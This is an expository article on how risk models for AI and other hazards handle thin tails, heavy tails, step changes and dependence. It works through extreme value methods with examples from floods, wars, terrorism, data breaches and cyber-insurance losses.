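# Harm distributions in AI risk models: thin tails, heavy tails and sudden jumps

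## What does it mean for a risk model to assume smooth harm?

A risk model describes, in equations or in words, how often harmful events happen and how much damage each one does. Insurers build them for hurricanes, and engineers for floods and reactor faults. Developers, regulators and insurers now do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), though the model is often implicit. For example, a rule requiring a company to add safeguards once its system reaches a given level of ability depends on an assumption about how harm grows with ability.

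*CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for tracking the risk of an AI system over time, starts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. *CENTRY* reduces these to one number, the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, which is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. That average gives a planner nearly all the information that matters for some kinds of harm but leaves out most of it for others, depending largely on how fast the probability of an event falls as its size grows.

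"Smooth harm" means that very large harms are so rare that they hardly affect total harm, and that harm rises gradually as capability or use increases.

### Frequency, severity and tails

Frequency is the number of harmful events per year or per unit of use. Severity is how much harm one event does, in money, deaths or another unit. The two can move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems that act on a user's behalf, finds signs that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest losses from single incidents are rising. Its examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits in 2026.

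The exceedance probability is the chance that an event is larger than a given size. Hydrologists usually quote it per year. In the 1960s the US government based its flood insurance programme on the flood that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. The return period is the average number of years between events of at least a given size. For this flood it is 100 years, hence the name "100-year flood". The name misleads people, because a house in that flood zone has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, as the US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. When events happen several times a year, the return period depends on both their frequency and the exceedance probability of each event. If there are ten losses a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding some size, a loss that large happens once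 a century on average.

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the large, rare events lie. Human height has a thin tail. The tallest and shortest adult men on record measured 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of only 4.8, according to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Nobody expects the next person to break the height record to be more than twice as tall as the last, but records for hurricane damage can jump that much. *Fat-Tailed Distributions* (Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz, 2011) lists Andrew as the costliest US hurricane before 2005, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars, and the next record-holder, Katrina, at $91 billion.

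In exact terms, a tail is thin if the exceedance probability falls at least as fast as an exponential, so that each fixed step up in size divides the remaining probability by at least some constant factor. A tail is heavy if the exceedance probability falls more slowly than any exponential. The best-known heavy tail is the power law, also called the Pareto distribution. With a minimum size m,

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

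where a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 2 or less, the variance, which is the usual measure of spread, is infinite; if a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. (Newman's exponent describes the probability density and equals a + 1.) Under a power law, doubling the size always divides the exceedance probability by the same number, 2^a, whether the step is from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

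The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, falls between these cases. Its tail is heavy by the definition above, but its mean and variance are always finite. Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), warns that it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very heavy-tailed one when its variance is high. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested 24 data sets and found it extremely difficult to tell a lognormal from a power law.

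### Two distributions with the same average

Suppose that two kinds of accident each cost $1 million on average. Losses from one follow an exponential distribution, and losses from the other follow a power law with a = 1.5. The mean of a power law with minimum loss m is m × a / (a − 1), which is 3m here, so the minimum loss is about $0.33 million. The table also includes a lognormal with the same mean and a wide spread (a standard deviation of 2 in the natural logarithm of the loss).

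| Chance that one loss exceeds | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 37% | 16% | 19% |
| $10 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 160 |
| $100 million | 4 in 10^44 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 5,200 |
| $1 billion | 5 in 10^435 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 160,000 |

A loss above $100 million is practically impossible under the exponential distribution. Under the power law, a company with 100 such accidents a year should expect one loss that large about every 52 years. The lognormal makes that loss even more likely, and the power law overtakes it only at larger losses. If the lognormal's spread is narrowed to 0.25 and its mean stays at $1 million, the chance of a loss above $100 million drops below 1 in 10^76.

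The difference would barely show in ordinary reports. One accident in a hundred costs more than $4.6 million under the exponential and more than $7.2 million under the power law, a gap that most managers would attribute to chance. Accidents costing between $1 million and $3 million are more common under the exponential. An analyst who had seen a few dozen accidents of each kind might well judge the power-law accidents milder.

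The two distributions also differ in how much further a large loss is expected to grow. If a loss has already passed $100 million, its expected final size is $101 million under the exponential distribution and $300 million under the power law.

### Why past averages mislead

The average of past losses is the natural estimate of the true mean, and it is a good one when tails are thin. When tails are heavy, a few rare events account for much of the mean, and a short record probably doesn't include them. In the example, the worst 1% of accidents account for about 6% of expected loss under the exponential and 22% under the power law, whose exponent of 1.5 is far from extreme. At an exponent of 1.13, which Taleb associates with the "80/20" rule, the worst 1% account for 59%, and Taleb notes that 92% of observations fall below the true mean. Most short records will therefore underestimate the mean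 loss.

Making the average ten times more precise takes 100 times as many observations under the exponential and about 1,000 times as many under the power law with a = 1.5. The average does converge on the mean when a lies between 1 and 2, because the law of large numbers holds for independent losses from any one distribution with a finite mean. Cooke and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that it never converges. But a record of practical length may be too short for the law to be of much use.

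The worst event on record is also an unsafe guide. Taleb's example is an engineer who builds a levee to the height of the worst past flood. That flood was worse than every flood before it, so a levee built by the same rule before it happened would have failed. Among 100 exponential losses with a mean of $1 million, the largest is about $5 million on average, and among 10,000 it is about $10 million. For the power law, the corresponding figures are $19 million and $415 million. Greater use of a product therefore brings losses larger than any seen during its trial, even if the product has not changed.

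Practitioners have sometimes responded by discounting the extreme event. Cooke and colleagues describe how actuaries at the US National Flood Insurance Program computed a "historical average" that gave 1% weight to 2005, the year of Katrina, so that it would not overwhelm the earlier years. Because flood losses are heavy-tailed, this discounts the observation that carries the most information about the mean, though it might be sensible if the tails were thin.

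### Four assumptions that people run together

A risk model that treats harm as smooth assumes that tails are thin, that harm rises gradually with capability or use, that events are independent, and that the distribution stays the same over time. Any one of these four assumptions can fail while the other three hold.

In war, the thin-tail assumption fails badly, but independence and constancy seem to hold. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 armed conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Over the last 500 years, large wars appear to have broken out independently and at a steady average rate. Their sizes follow a heavy tail with an exponent of about two thirds, which implies an infinite mean. A heavy tail also doesn't require a jump in expected harm as activity grows. If a delivery company's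 losses follow the power law with a = 1.5, doubling its deliveries exactly doubles its expected loss.

Harm can fail to grow gradually even when its tail is thin. This happens through a step change, a jump in harm caused by a small increase in capability, access or scale of use. For example, a task might have ten stages and do damage only when someone completes all ten. An AI system that can complete nine causes no loss, so a plot of harm against ability up to that point would be a flat line at zero. A slightly better system can complete the tenth, and each attempt then causes an average loss of $1 million. If these losses are independent and follow the same exponential distribution every year, no single loss is extreme and the tail is thin at both levels of ability.

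To see why independence matters, suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a software fault that costs the firm $100,000. If the faults are unrelated, total losses come to about $10 million a year and rarely exceed $13 million. Now suppose all the firms rely on one component, so that they fail together or not at all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The expected total is still $10 million a year, but each year now has a 99% chance of no losses and a 1% chance of $1 billion in losses. Each firm's own loss is as small and predictable as before. Analysts can record the bad year as either 10,000 small events or one enormous event, so they easily mistake dependence for a heavy tail.

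Water engineers call the idea that the distribution stays the same "stationarity". Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, define it as natural systems fluctuating within an unchanging envelope of variability, and say that engineers across the developed world designed water systems on that basis. Paving over a river basin breaks stationarity because more rain runs straight into the river, so the old 100-year flood comes more often. Stationarity can fail even if the tail stays thin. If losses are exponential but their mean grows by 10% a year, the expected average loss over the previous ten years is only 61% of this year's mean.

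Analysts can rarely tell from real records which assumption has failed. Cooke and colleagues plotted the running average of US property damage from natural disasters between 2000 and 2008 and found that it rose. Disasters could have been getting worse, but the rise could equally have come from a very heavy tail, whose running average tends to drift upwards as rare large events occur. When Cooke and colleagues shuffled the data into random orders, the plots looked quite different from one another, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

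### The objection that real harm has a ceiling

No accident can destroy more wealth than exists or kill more people than are alive. An infinite mean is therefore impossible in practice and is an artefact of the model, so a critic may fairly ask whether the whole worry is too. Ceilings also appear in data. For almost a dozen of their data sets, including those on forest fires and earthquakes, Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with a cut-off, beyond which probability falls quickly, fitted clearly better than a pure power law.

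The objection leaves open where the cut-off lies. If losses follow a power law with the exponent of the war data, two thirds, and a minimum of $1 million, then capping them at $1 billion gives a mean of $28 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion increases the mean to $298 million. Both versions assign the same probability to every loss below $1 billion, so a record of smaller losses could not distinguish them. With a = 1.5, the mean hardly depends on the cap. In the earlier example, capping every loss at $100 million lowers the mean by about 4%, though the cap still matters a great deal to anyone whom a larger loss would bankrupt.

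Cirillo and Taleb accounted for the fact that a war cannot kill more people than are alive, setting the ceiling at the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. They transformed the casualty figures to remove the ceiling, fitted an unbounded heavy tail, and converted the result back into a bounded one. The resulting mean was finite. With past wars rescaled to today's population, it was 1.9 to 2.9 times the plain average of the data, depending on the smallest war they counted. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion changed the estimate by about a tenth. No war in their data killed more than 19% of the people then alive, so the historical record lies well below the ceiling, in the range where bounded and unbounded tails look the same.

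An upper limit on harm is reassuring when someone can say where it is and show that the harm below it is bearable. An insurer that caps its payout on each policy can do both for a single claim. For society as a whole, knowing that harm is finite is not enough to locate the limit or to show that society could bear the harm below it.

### Assuming smoothness by formula or by method

A risk model can assume thin tails openly, through its choice of formula. An analyst who fits an exponential distribution or a bell curve to losses is assuming, before seeing any extreme event, that extreme events will not matter. Critics can see this assumption in the equations and dispute it.

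The assumption is harder to spot when a team never names a distribution but uses methods that are sound only if tails are thin, such as reporting the average of past incidents or inferring safety from a run of uneventful trials. In *When heavy tails disrupt statistical inference*, Vogel, Papalexiou and colleagues (2025) tested three standard statistical tools: the law of large numbers, the central limit theorem (which says that averages scatter around the true mean in a bell curve) and the bootstrap (which gauges uncertainty by resampling the data). Heavy tails disrupted all three, in some cases severely, even for distributions with finite mean and variance.

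*CENTRY* defines risk as expected harm. This is legitimate whenever the mean is finite, and it leaves the shape of the tail open. The thin-tail assumption comes in if someone then estimates the mean from the harms seen so far. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) objects more broadly to judging AI systems by average performance, arguing that where losses have a long tail, evaluators should measure the tail. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, keeps expected loss but requires evaluators to examine severe scenarios even when that figure is favourable. It gives a number for the tail only where someone can defend a loss distribution.

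## How can anyone estimate harms larger than any on record?

The usual tool for estimating how often unprecedented losses will occur is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists, seismologists and insurers use to extrapolate from the largest events on record to larger ones. It relies on the fact that the far ends of very different distributions resemble one another, so an analyst can estimate a tail without knowing the rest of the distribution.

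### The largest loss

The oldest result describes the largest of n independent losses from one distribution. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published it in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a full proof in 1943. The largest loss tends to grow with n, so statisticians shift and rescale it by amounts that depend on n. If its distribution then settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape must belong to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family.

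Two familiar distributions show how this happens. For exponential losses with a mean of 1, the chance that all n losses stay below x is (1 − e^(−x))^n. Substituting x = ln n + y gives (1 − e^(−y)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−y)), the Gumbel family, as n grows. For a power law with a minimum loss of 1, substituting x = n^(1/a) × y gives (1 − y^(−a)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−y^(−a)), the Fréchet family. Ten times as many losses therefore add about 2.3 to the largest exponential loss, but multiply the largest power-law loss by about 4.6 when a = 1.5. The Weibull family covers losses with a fixed upper limit.

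A single formula includes all three:

P(largest ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − c)/s]^(−1/ξ))

Here c, s and ξ are the location, scale and shape parameters. The distribution is Fréchet when ξ is positive, Weibull when ξ is negative, and Gumbel in the limit as ξ approaches 0.

### Losses above a threshold

Analysts can fit this formula to the largest loss of each year, but doing so wastes data. A year with three enormous losses contributes only one of them. Since the 1970s many have used every loss above a high threshold instead. James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan supplied the theorem that justifies this. Call the amount by which a loss passes the threshold its excess. Under mild conditions, as the threshold rises, the excesses come to follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

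P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of an excess, in money or deaths, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential, e^(−x/β). When ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law with a = 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite if ξ ≥ 0.5 and the mean is infinite if ξ ≥ 1. When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than β/|ξ|.

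Statisticians call the resulting procedure "peaks over threshold". The analyst first chooses a threshold, and *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 methods for doing so. A high threshold leaves few losses to work with, while a low one lets in ordinary losses, which may follow a different pattern. Analysts often plot the average excess against the threshold. Under the generalised Pareto formula, the average excess is β/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1, and it changes in a straight line as the threshold rises. The analyst therefore looks for the lowest threshold beyond which the plot is roughly straight. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least 20 or so losses.

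The analyst then estimates β and ξ, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. To check the fit, the analyst compares the fitted curve with the data and repeats the exercise at higher thresholds. If the formula holds, ξ stays the same while β rises by ξ dollars for every dollar added to the threshold. To extrapolate, the analyst multiplies the yearly number of losses above the threshold by the formula's probability that such a loss exceeds a chosen size. This gives the yearly rate of losses beyond that size, and the return period is 1 divided by that rate. The steps are the same for rainfall, cyberattacks or the rare harmful outputs of a language model.

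### A worked example

Suppose two losses a year exceed $10 million and β is $10 million. The table gives the average number of years between losses that exceed the $10 million threshold by more than a given amount.

| ξ | $10 million above | $100 million above | $1 billion above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 11,000 | about 10^43 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 75 | 230,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 50 |

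A loss more than $1 billion above the threshold is effectively impossible at ξ = 0, but happens about once every 1,300 years at ξ = 0.5 and about once every 50 years at ξ = 1. But the first column hardly changes from row to row, so the moderate losses that make up most records are little help in estimating ξ.

How well could a real record pin ξ down? With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. Ten years of records in this example would contain about 20 such losses. If the estimate came out at 0.5, its standard error would be 0.34 and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 1.16. With β still at $10 million, the lower end means that no loss can ever pass the threshold by more than about $60 million. The upper end means a billion-dollar excess every 30 years. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would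 take about 860 losses, or 430 years of records. (The standard error formula assumes a large sample, so for 20 losses it is only a rough guide.)

Another problem is that ξ may not have reached its limiting value at the sizes where data exist. The lognormal has a heavy tail, but its ξ approaches a limit of 0, and does so very slowly. For the wide lognormal in the earlier comparison of accidents, the value of ξ that best describes the tail is about 0.66 near $10 million and still 0.39 near $1 billion. An analyst who used the value at $10 million to extrapolate to $1 billion would overstate the chance of a loss that large by a factor of four or five. Extrapolation can also understate the chance of large losses. Belzile and Davison point out that fits to bell-curve data give negative values of ξ in practice, although the bell curve's limiting ξ is also 0.

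### The Hill estimator

An analyst who already believes that the tail is a power law can estimate ξ with a shortcut that Bruce Hill published in 1975. The analyst divides each loss above the threshold by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each ratio, and averages the results. This average estimates ξ because, under a power law, the logarithms follow an exponential distribution whose mean is ξ.

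Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $10 million, at $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $100 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which average 0.99. The estimated tail exponent is the reciprocal of that average, about 1, which is close to the point where the mean becomes infinite. Without the $100 million loss, the average falls to 0.67 and the estimated exponent rises to 1.5.

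The Hill estimator's standard error is only ξ/√k, a third of the general method's when ξ is 0.5. But it can return only positive values, so it indicates a power-law tail even for data that have none. Its estimate also changes when the same amount is added to every loss and to the threshold. In the example, adding $5 million in fixed legal costs would lower the estimate from 0.99 to 0.79. Belzile and Davison tried several estimators on summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. As they lowered the threshold to include more days, the Hill estimate of the 100-year rainfall kept rising, while the maximum likelihood estimate stayed roughly constant.

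### Testing for a power law

If both axes of a plot are logarithmic, a power law's exceedance probability is a straight line with slope −a. Since Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century, many researchers have taken a roughly straight plot as proof of a power law and read the exponent off the slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that both inferences can be wrong. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. They also simulated 10,000 values from a power law with a = 1.5. Straight lines fitted to histograms of these values gave exponents between 0.2 and 0.5, which imply an infinite mean, although the true mean was finite. The calculated margins of error did not indicate the error in these estimates.

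Their replacement has three stages. First, the analyst estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, which for continuous data is equivalent to the Hill estimator, and chooses the threshold at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. Second, the analyst tests the goodness of fit by simulating perhaps 2,500 data sets from the fitted power law, fitting each one afresh, and counting how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs. If 10% or fewer do, the analyst rejects the power law. Otherwise, the third stage is to compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. The analyst calculates how probable the data are under each distribution and checks whether the difference is too large to be due to chance.

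Of the 24 data sets, 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test, including those on wars, terrorist attacks and electrical blackouts. But the power law was judged the only good fit for just one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. The comparison ruled out the lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads, where the power law had already failed. Passing the goodness-of-fit test means little when data are scarce, because with 100 or fewer values even data from an exponential distribution usually pass. The failure to rule out the lognormal matters more for estimates of very large harms, because curves that fit the available data about equally well can differ greatly in how often they predict a catastrophe.

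A data set can also fail the test even though it follows a power law exactly in the long run, because the test assumes that each observation is independent of the others. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) argues that data from complex systems violate this assumption in virtually every case of interest. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) proposes finding how much correlation an analyst would have to assume before the test no longer rejects the power law.

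### War deaths and the finite maximum

War has one of the longest records of any large harm. In the mid-20th century, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars break out at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested both ideas on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law with a tail exponent of 0.53 comfortably passed a goodness-of-fit test on the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Under this model, a war with at least 16.6 million battle deaths, the toll of the Second World War, happens about once every 161 years.

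Cirillo and Taleb applied peaks over threshold to their longer and rougher record, which also counts civilian deaths. They set the threshold at 25,000 deaths, which left 331 of their 565 conflicts, and estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. Some of the death tolls are very unreliable. The usual figure for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million, which Cirillo and Taleb think could be ten times too high. But ξ depends mostly on the ratios between the tolls of large wars, so such errors change it little. When Cirillo and Taleb resampled the data 100,000 times, fewer than 0.5% of the samples gave a ξ of 1 or less.

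Both analyses therefore point to an infinite mean. To allow for the finite population, Cirillo and Taleb replace each death toll y with

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

where L is the smallest war counted and H is the world population. With H at 7.2 billion, 73 million deaths (their figure for the Second World War) become 73.4 million. A war that killed half of humanity, 3.6 billion people, would become 5.0 billion, and one that killed everybody would become infinite. Once converted back, their generalised Pareto fit to z gives wars above 145,000 deaths, rescaled to today's population, a mean of 36.9 million deaths, against a plain average of 17.7 million. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, recommend the method for other harms with a remote ceiling, and in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) they used it on pandemics.

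Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that nothing in the data supports this particular formula for z. Corral kept the tail exponent from the pandemic paper, 0.617, and tried other ways of ending the tail. The mean for pandemics with more than 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.6 million to 25.7 million, with the highest figure coming from Cirillo and Taleb's formula. Corral also showed that their formula concentrates probability just below the ceiling, which implies that a pandemic that killed nearly everyone would be likelier than one that killed somewhat fewer. Since the data contain no events near the ceiling, Corral concludes that calculating a mean is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk.

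The lowest of Corral's figures is hard to believe because it assumes a cut-off that starts at around 1% of the world's population, and the 1918 influenza probably killed a larger share than that. But the objection doesn't depend on this figure, since simply cutting the power law off at the world population gives 17.9 million, about 30% less than Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives. Exceedance probabilities well below the ceiling are more reliable than the mean. With Corral's exponent and a population of 8 billion, Cirillo and Taleb's formula lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills more than a billion people by only about 4% compared with an unlimited power law. An analyst can defend such an estimate without knowing how the tail ends, provided that the power law holds for pandemics of that size.

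### Terrorism and the choice of threshold

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) removed the 2001 attacks and used the rest to estimate how likely at least one attack of that size had been. Fitted to attacks with at least ten deaths, a power law gave a probability of 30%, a lognormal gave 11%, and a stretched exponential (another heavy-tailed curve that eventually falls faster than a power law) gave 19%. Letting the threshold vary as well raised the power law's estimate to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. The paper concluded that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier.

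In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the same data at several thresholds.

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Estimated ξ | Chance of an attack as large as 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0% |

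Raising the threshold changed the estimate from a heavy tail to a thin one. Reich and Porter lean towards the higher thresholds, and compare the choice to studying extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to tropical storms. But the last estimate of ξ rests on only 33 attacks, and its 90% interval runs from −0.45 to 0.25. Reich and Porter acknowledge that the pure power law's results depend much less on the threshold. This is partly because a pure power law cannot produce a thin tail, whatever the data.

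Even the intervals may be too narrow. Clauset and Woodard used the bootstrap to calculate theirs. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in another *Discussion* of the paper, tested that method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability of a catastrophe. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained it 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

### Dragon kings

At the highest threshold, Reich and Porter's model assigns almost no probability to an attack that happened. Either the model is wrong, or something set that attack apart from the others. The physicist Didier Sornette argued for the second kind of explanation in several other fields. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he called events "dragon kings" if they are larger or more frequent than the power law for the other events predicts. The follow-up, *Dragon-kings* (2012),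 attributes them to amplifying mechanisms that are not fully active in smaller events.

Suppose that ordinary losses come from unrelated faults and have ξ = 0 and β = $10 million. Suppose also that a component shared by every customer fails once in 50 years on average, and that each failure costs more than $1 billion. A ten-year record has an 82% chance of containing no such failure. From such a record, an analyst would estimate ξ at about 0 and call a billion-dollar loss practically impossible. No choice of threshold or estimator would help, because the record contains no trace of the mechanism, but an engineer who examined the shared component might find it.

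It is still unclear how common dragon kings are. Sornette stresses that there is no single method for diagnosing them. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings*, devised a test to tell them apart from the ordinary scatter of a power-law tail, and tried it on natural disasters, financial crashes and electricity price spikes. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the evidence as inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes. Clauset and Woodard (2014), by contrast, argue in their *Rejoinder* that the sizes of terrorist attacks worldwide form such a smooth curve that the frequency of small attacks may be a good guide to the frequency of huge ones. Tests like Janczura and Weron's need a dragon king in the data, so they can't help anyone anticipate the first one.

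### Dependence and changing conditions

Every fit described so far treats the excesses as independent. But large losses often come in clusters, as when one storm brings three days of record rain, and the usual remedy is to keep only the peak of each cluster. Ignoring clusters makes estimates look more precise than they are. If the 20 losses in the worked example came from five incidents that each produced four nearly identical claims, the record would contain only five independent losses, and the standard error of ξ would be 0.67 instead of 0.34. Deciding which losses belong to one event can be subjective. For example, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) ask in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* whether the two world wars should count as active phases of a single conflict.

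The fits also depend on the future resembling the record. If β in the worked example doubled to $20 million without anyone noticing, the return period of the billion-dollar excess at ξ = 0.5 would fall from 1,300 years to about 340. Large harms also become more likely if events become more frequent. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 4–12% chance of another attack on the scale of 2001 in the decade from 2012 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 19–46% chance if there were 2,000. They add that their data reflect past efforts to prevent attacks, so the estimates hold only if those efforts continue to work about as well.

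Heavy tails make such changes hard to detect. Only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. When Clauset simulated histories in which nothing had changed, 62% contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the later period, which many scholars see as a "long peace". The post-war pattern would have to last roughly another century to become statistically distinguishable from chance.

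Fagan and colleagues used a method they had calibrated on simulated power-law data, and included civil and colonial wars as well as wars between states. They did find changes, around 1910 and 1950 among other dates. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis of the same 95 wars that Clauset studied. That analysis also found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change, though 1939 and 1965 were strong candidates too. These results are compatible with Clauset's, which rule out only a dramatic shift. If a smaller shift did occur around 1950, the estimate of one war on the scale of the Second World War every 161 years averages over two different eras and may be wrong for the present one.

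## How heavy are the tails of losses from software failures and cyberattacks?

Software failures and cyberattacks have a longer loss record than AI systems do, and one fault or attack can harm many users at once. The large datasets on them all show heavy tails. Researchers disagree about whether the tail exponent is below 1 or somewhat above it. An exponent below 1 would make the mean infinite unless losses have an upper limit. Their estimates depend on the unit of harm, which losses become public, and a handful of billion-dollar figures that are often little better than guesses.

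### Records lost in data breaches

The earliest studies measured breaches by the number of personal records exposed, since victims rarely disclose costs. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 breaches, mostly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008. The largest, at the retailer TJX, exposed about 90 million identities. Above roughly 70,000 identities, breach sizes followed a power law with a = 0.7 ± 0.1. The stretched exponential, a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a limiting case, fit better only below that threshold, where Maillart and Sornette believe the record is missing many small breaches.

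The number of breaches grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the mix of small and large breaches hardly changed. The mix was also similar across companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. With an exponent of about 0.7, a longer record tends to include much larger breaches, so total losses grow faster than the number of breaches. Twice as many breaches typically expose about 2.7 times as many identities (2 to the power 1/0.7). The average loss per breach would therefore rise, and the internet would seem to become more dangerous, even if nothing about it had changed.

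An organisation cannot lose more records than it holds. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches grew with the number of employees raised to the power 1.3, so an organisation with ten times the staff could suffer a breach about 20 times as large. They inferred that once attackers are inside, stealing many records takes little more effort than stealing a few. On this account, much of the heavy tail comes from the wide range in the sizes of organisations. Concentrating more data in one place would lengthen the tail even if attackers became no more skilful.

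Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, described breach sizes with a lognormal distribution instead of a power law. They fitted more than 20 distributions to the full range of sizes in 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to September 2015, and their goodness-of-fit test rejected all but the lognormal. The lognormal fitted less well above a million records, the range that matters most for extreme losses, and they acknowledged that its tail is indistinguishable from the earlier power law. They found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade, and attributed reports of alarming year-on-year rises to the heavy tail.

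The two descriptions diverge for breaches larger than those on record. Edwards and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one malicious breach in the following year at 99.3% for a million records, 53.6% for 10 million and 5.8% for 130 million, the size of the largest breach in their data. If breaches occur independently, these figures imply that a breach of 10 million records is about 6.5 times rarer than one of a million, as under a power law with a = 0.8. Between 10 million and 130 million, the frequency falls as it would with a = 1.0. The lognormal keeps steepening, so a breach of a billion records is much rarer under it than under a power law with a constant exponent of 0.7.

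Neither curve describes financial losses, but Edwards and colleagues tried two formulas for converting records into costs. At a flat $201 per record, a breach of 80 million records, like the one at the health insurer Anthem in 2015, costs $16 billion. If cost instead grows as the 0.76 power of the number of records, the same breach costs about $2.1 billion. The choice of formula also changes the tail. If records follow a power law with a = 0.7, then under the second formula costs follow a power law with a = 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92. Including the ±0.1 uncertainty in the exponent for records gives a range of 0.79 to 1.05 for costs, so the mean cost could be finite or infinite.

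### Losses in money

The insurance data company Advisen collects cyber losses from news media, regulators and other public sources. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) examined Advisen's records of 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020. Only 4,667 of these events (3.5%) had a recorded loss above zero. Of those, 85% cost less than $2 million, 1.4% more than $100 million, and 0.17%, about eight events, more than $1 billion. The mean loss was $16.8 million, about 160 times the median of $108,000. The costliest 0.5%, about 23 events, cost about as much as all the others combined.

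In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) studied 3,792 losses from the same database, all at companies whose revenue and staff numbers they had. They calculated Hill estimates of the tail exponent for each type of event and each business sector, at many thresholds. They typically got estimates below 0.5 and concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

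The estimates are not enough to support this conclusion, because the Hill estimator can give exponents below 1 even for distributions whose mean is finite. A lognormal with the same mean and median as the Advisen losses would put 18% of losses above $2 million, 1.6% above $100 million and 0.2% above $1 billion. The recorded shares are 15%, 1.4% and 0.17%. For that lognormal, the Hill estimator would give an exponent of about 0.6 using the largest 16% of losses and 0.93 using the largest 1%, and would reach 1 only at around the top 0.5%.

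Even if the mean loss is finite, it would be hard to estimate. For this lognormal, the average of 4,667 losses has a standard error more than twice the true mean.

The largest figures in the database are the least reliable. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, point out that losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and that companies may never pay some of them in full. A few such figures can make up most of an industry's recorded losses. In the information sector, a single $5 billion loss accounts for about 60% of the total across 668 losses.

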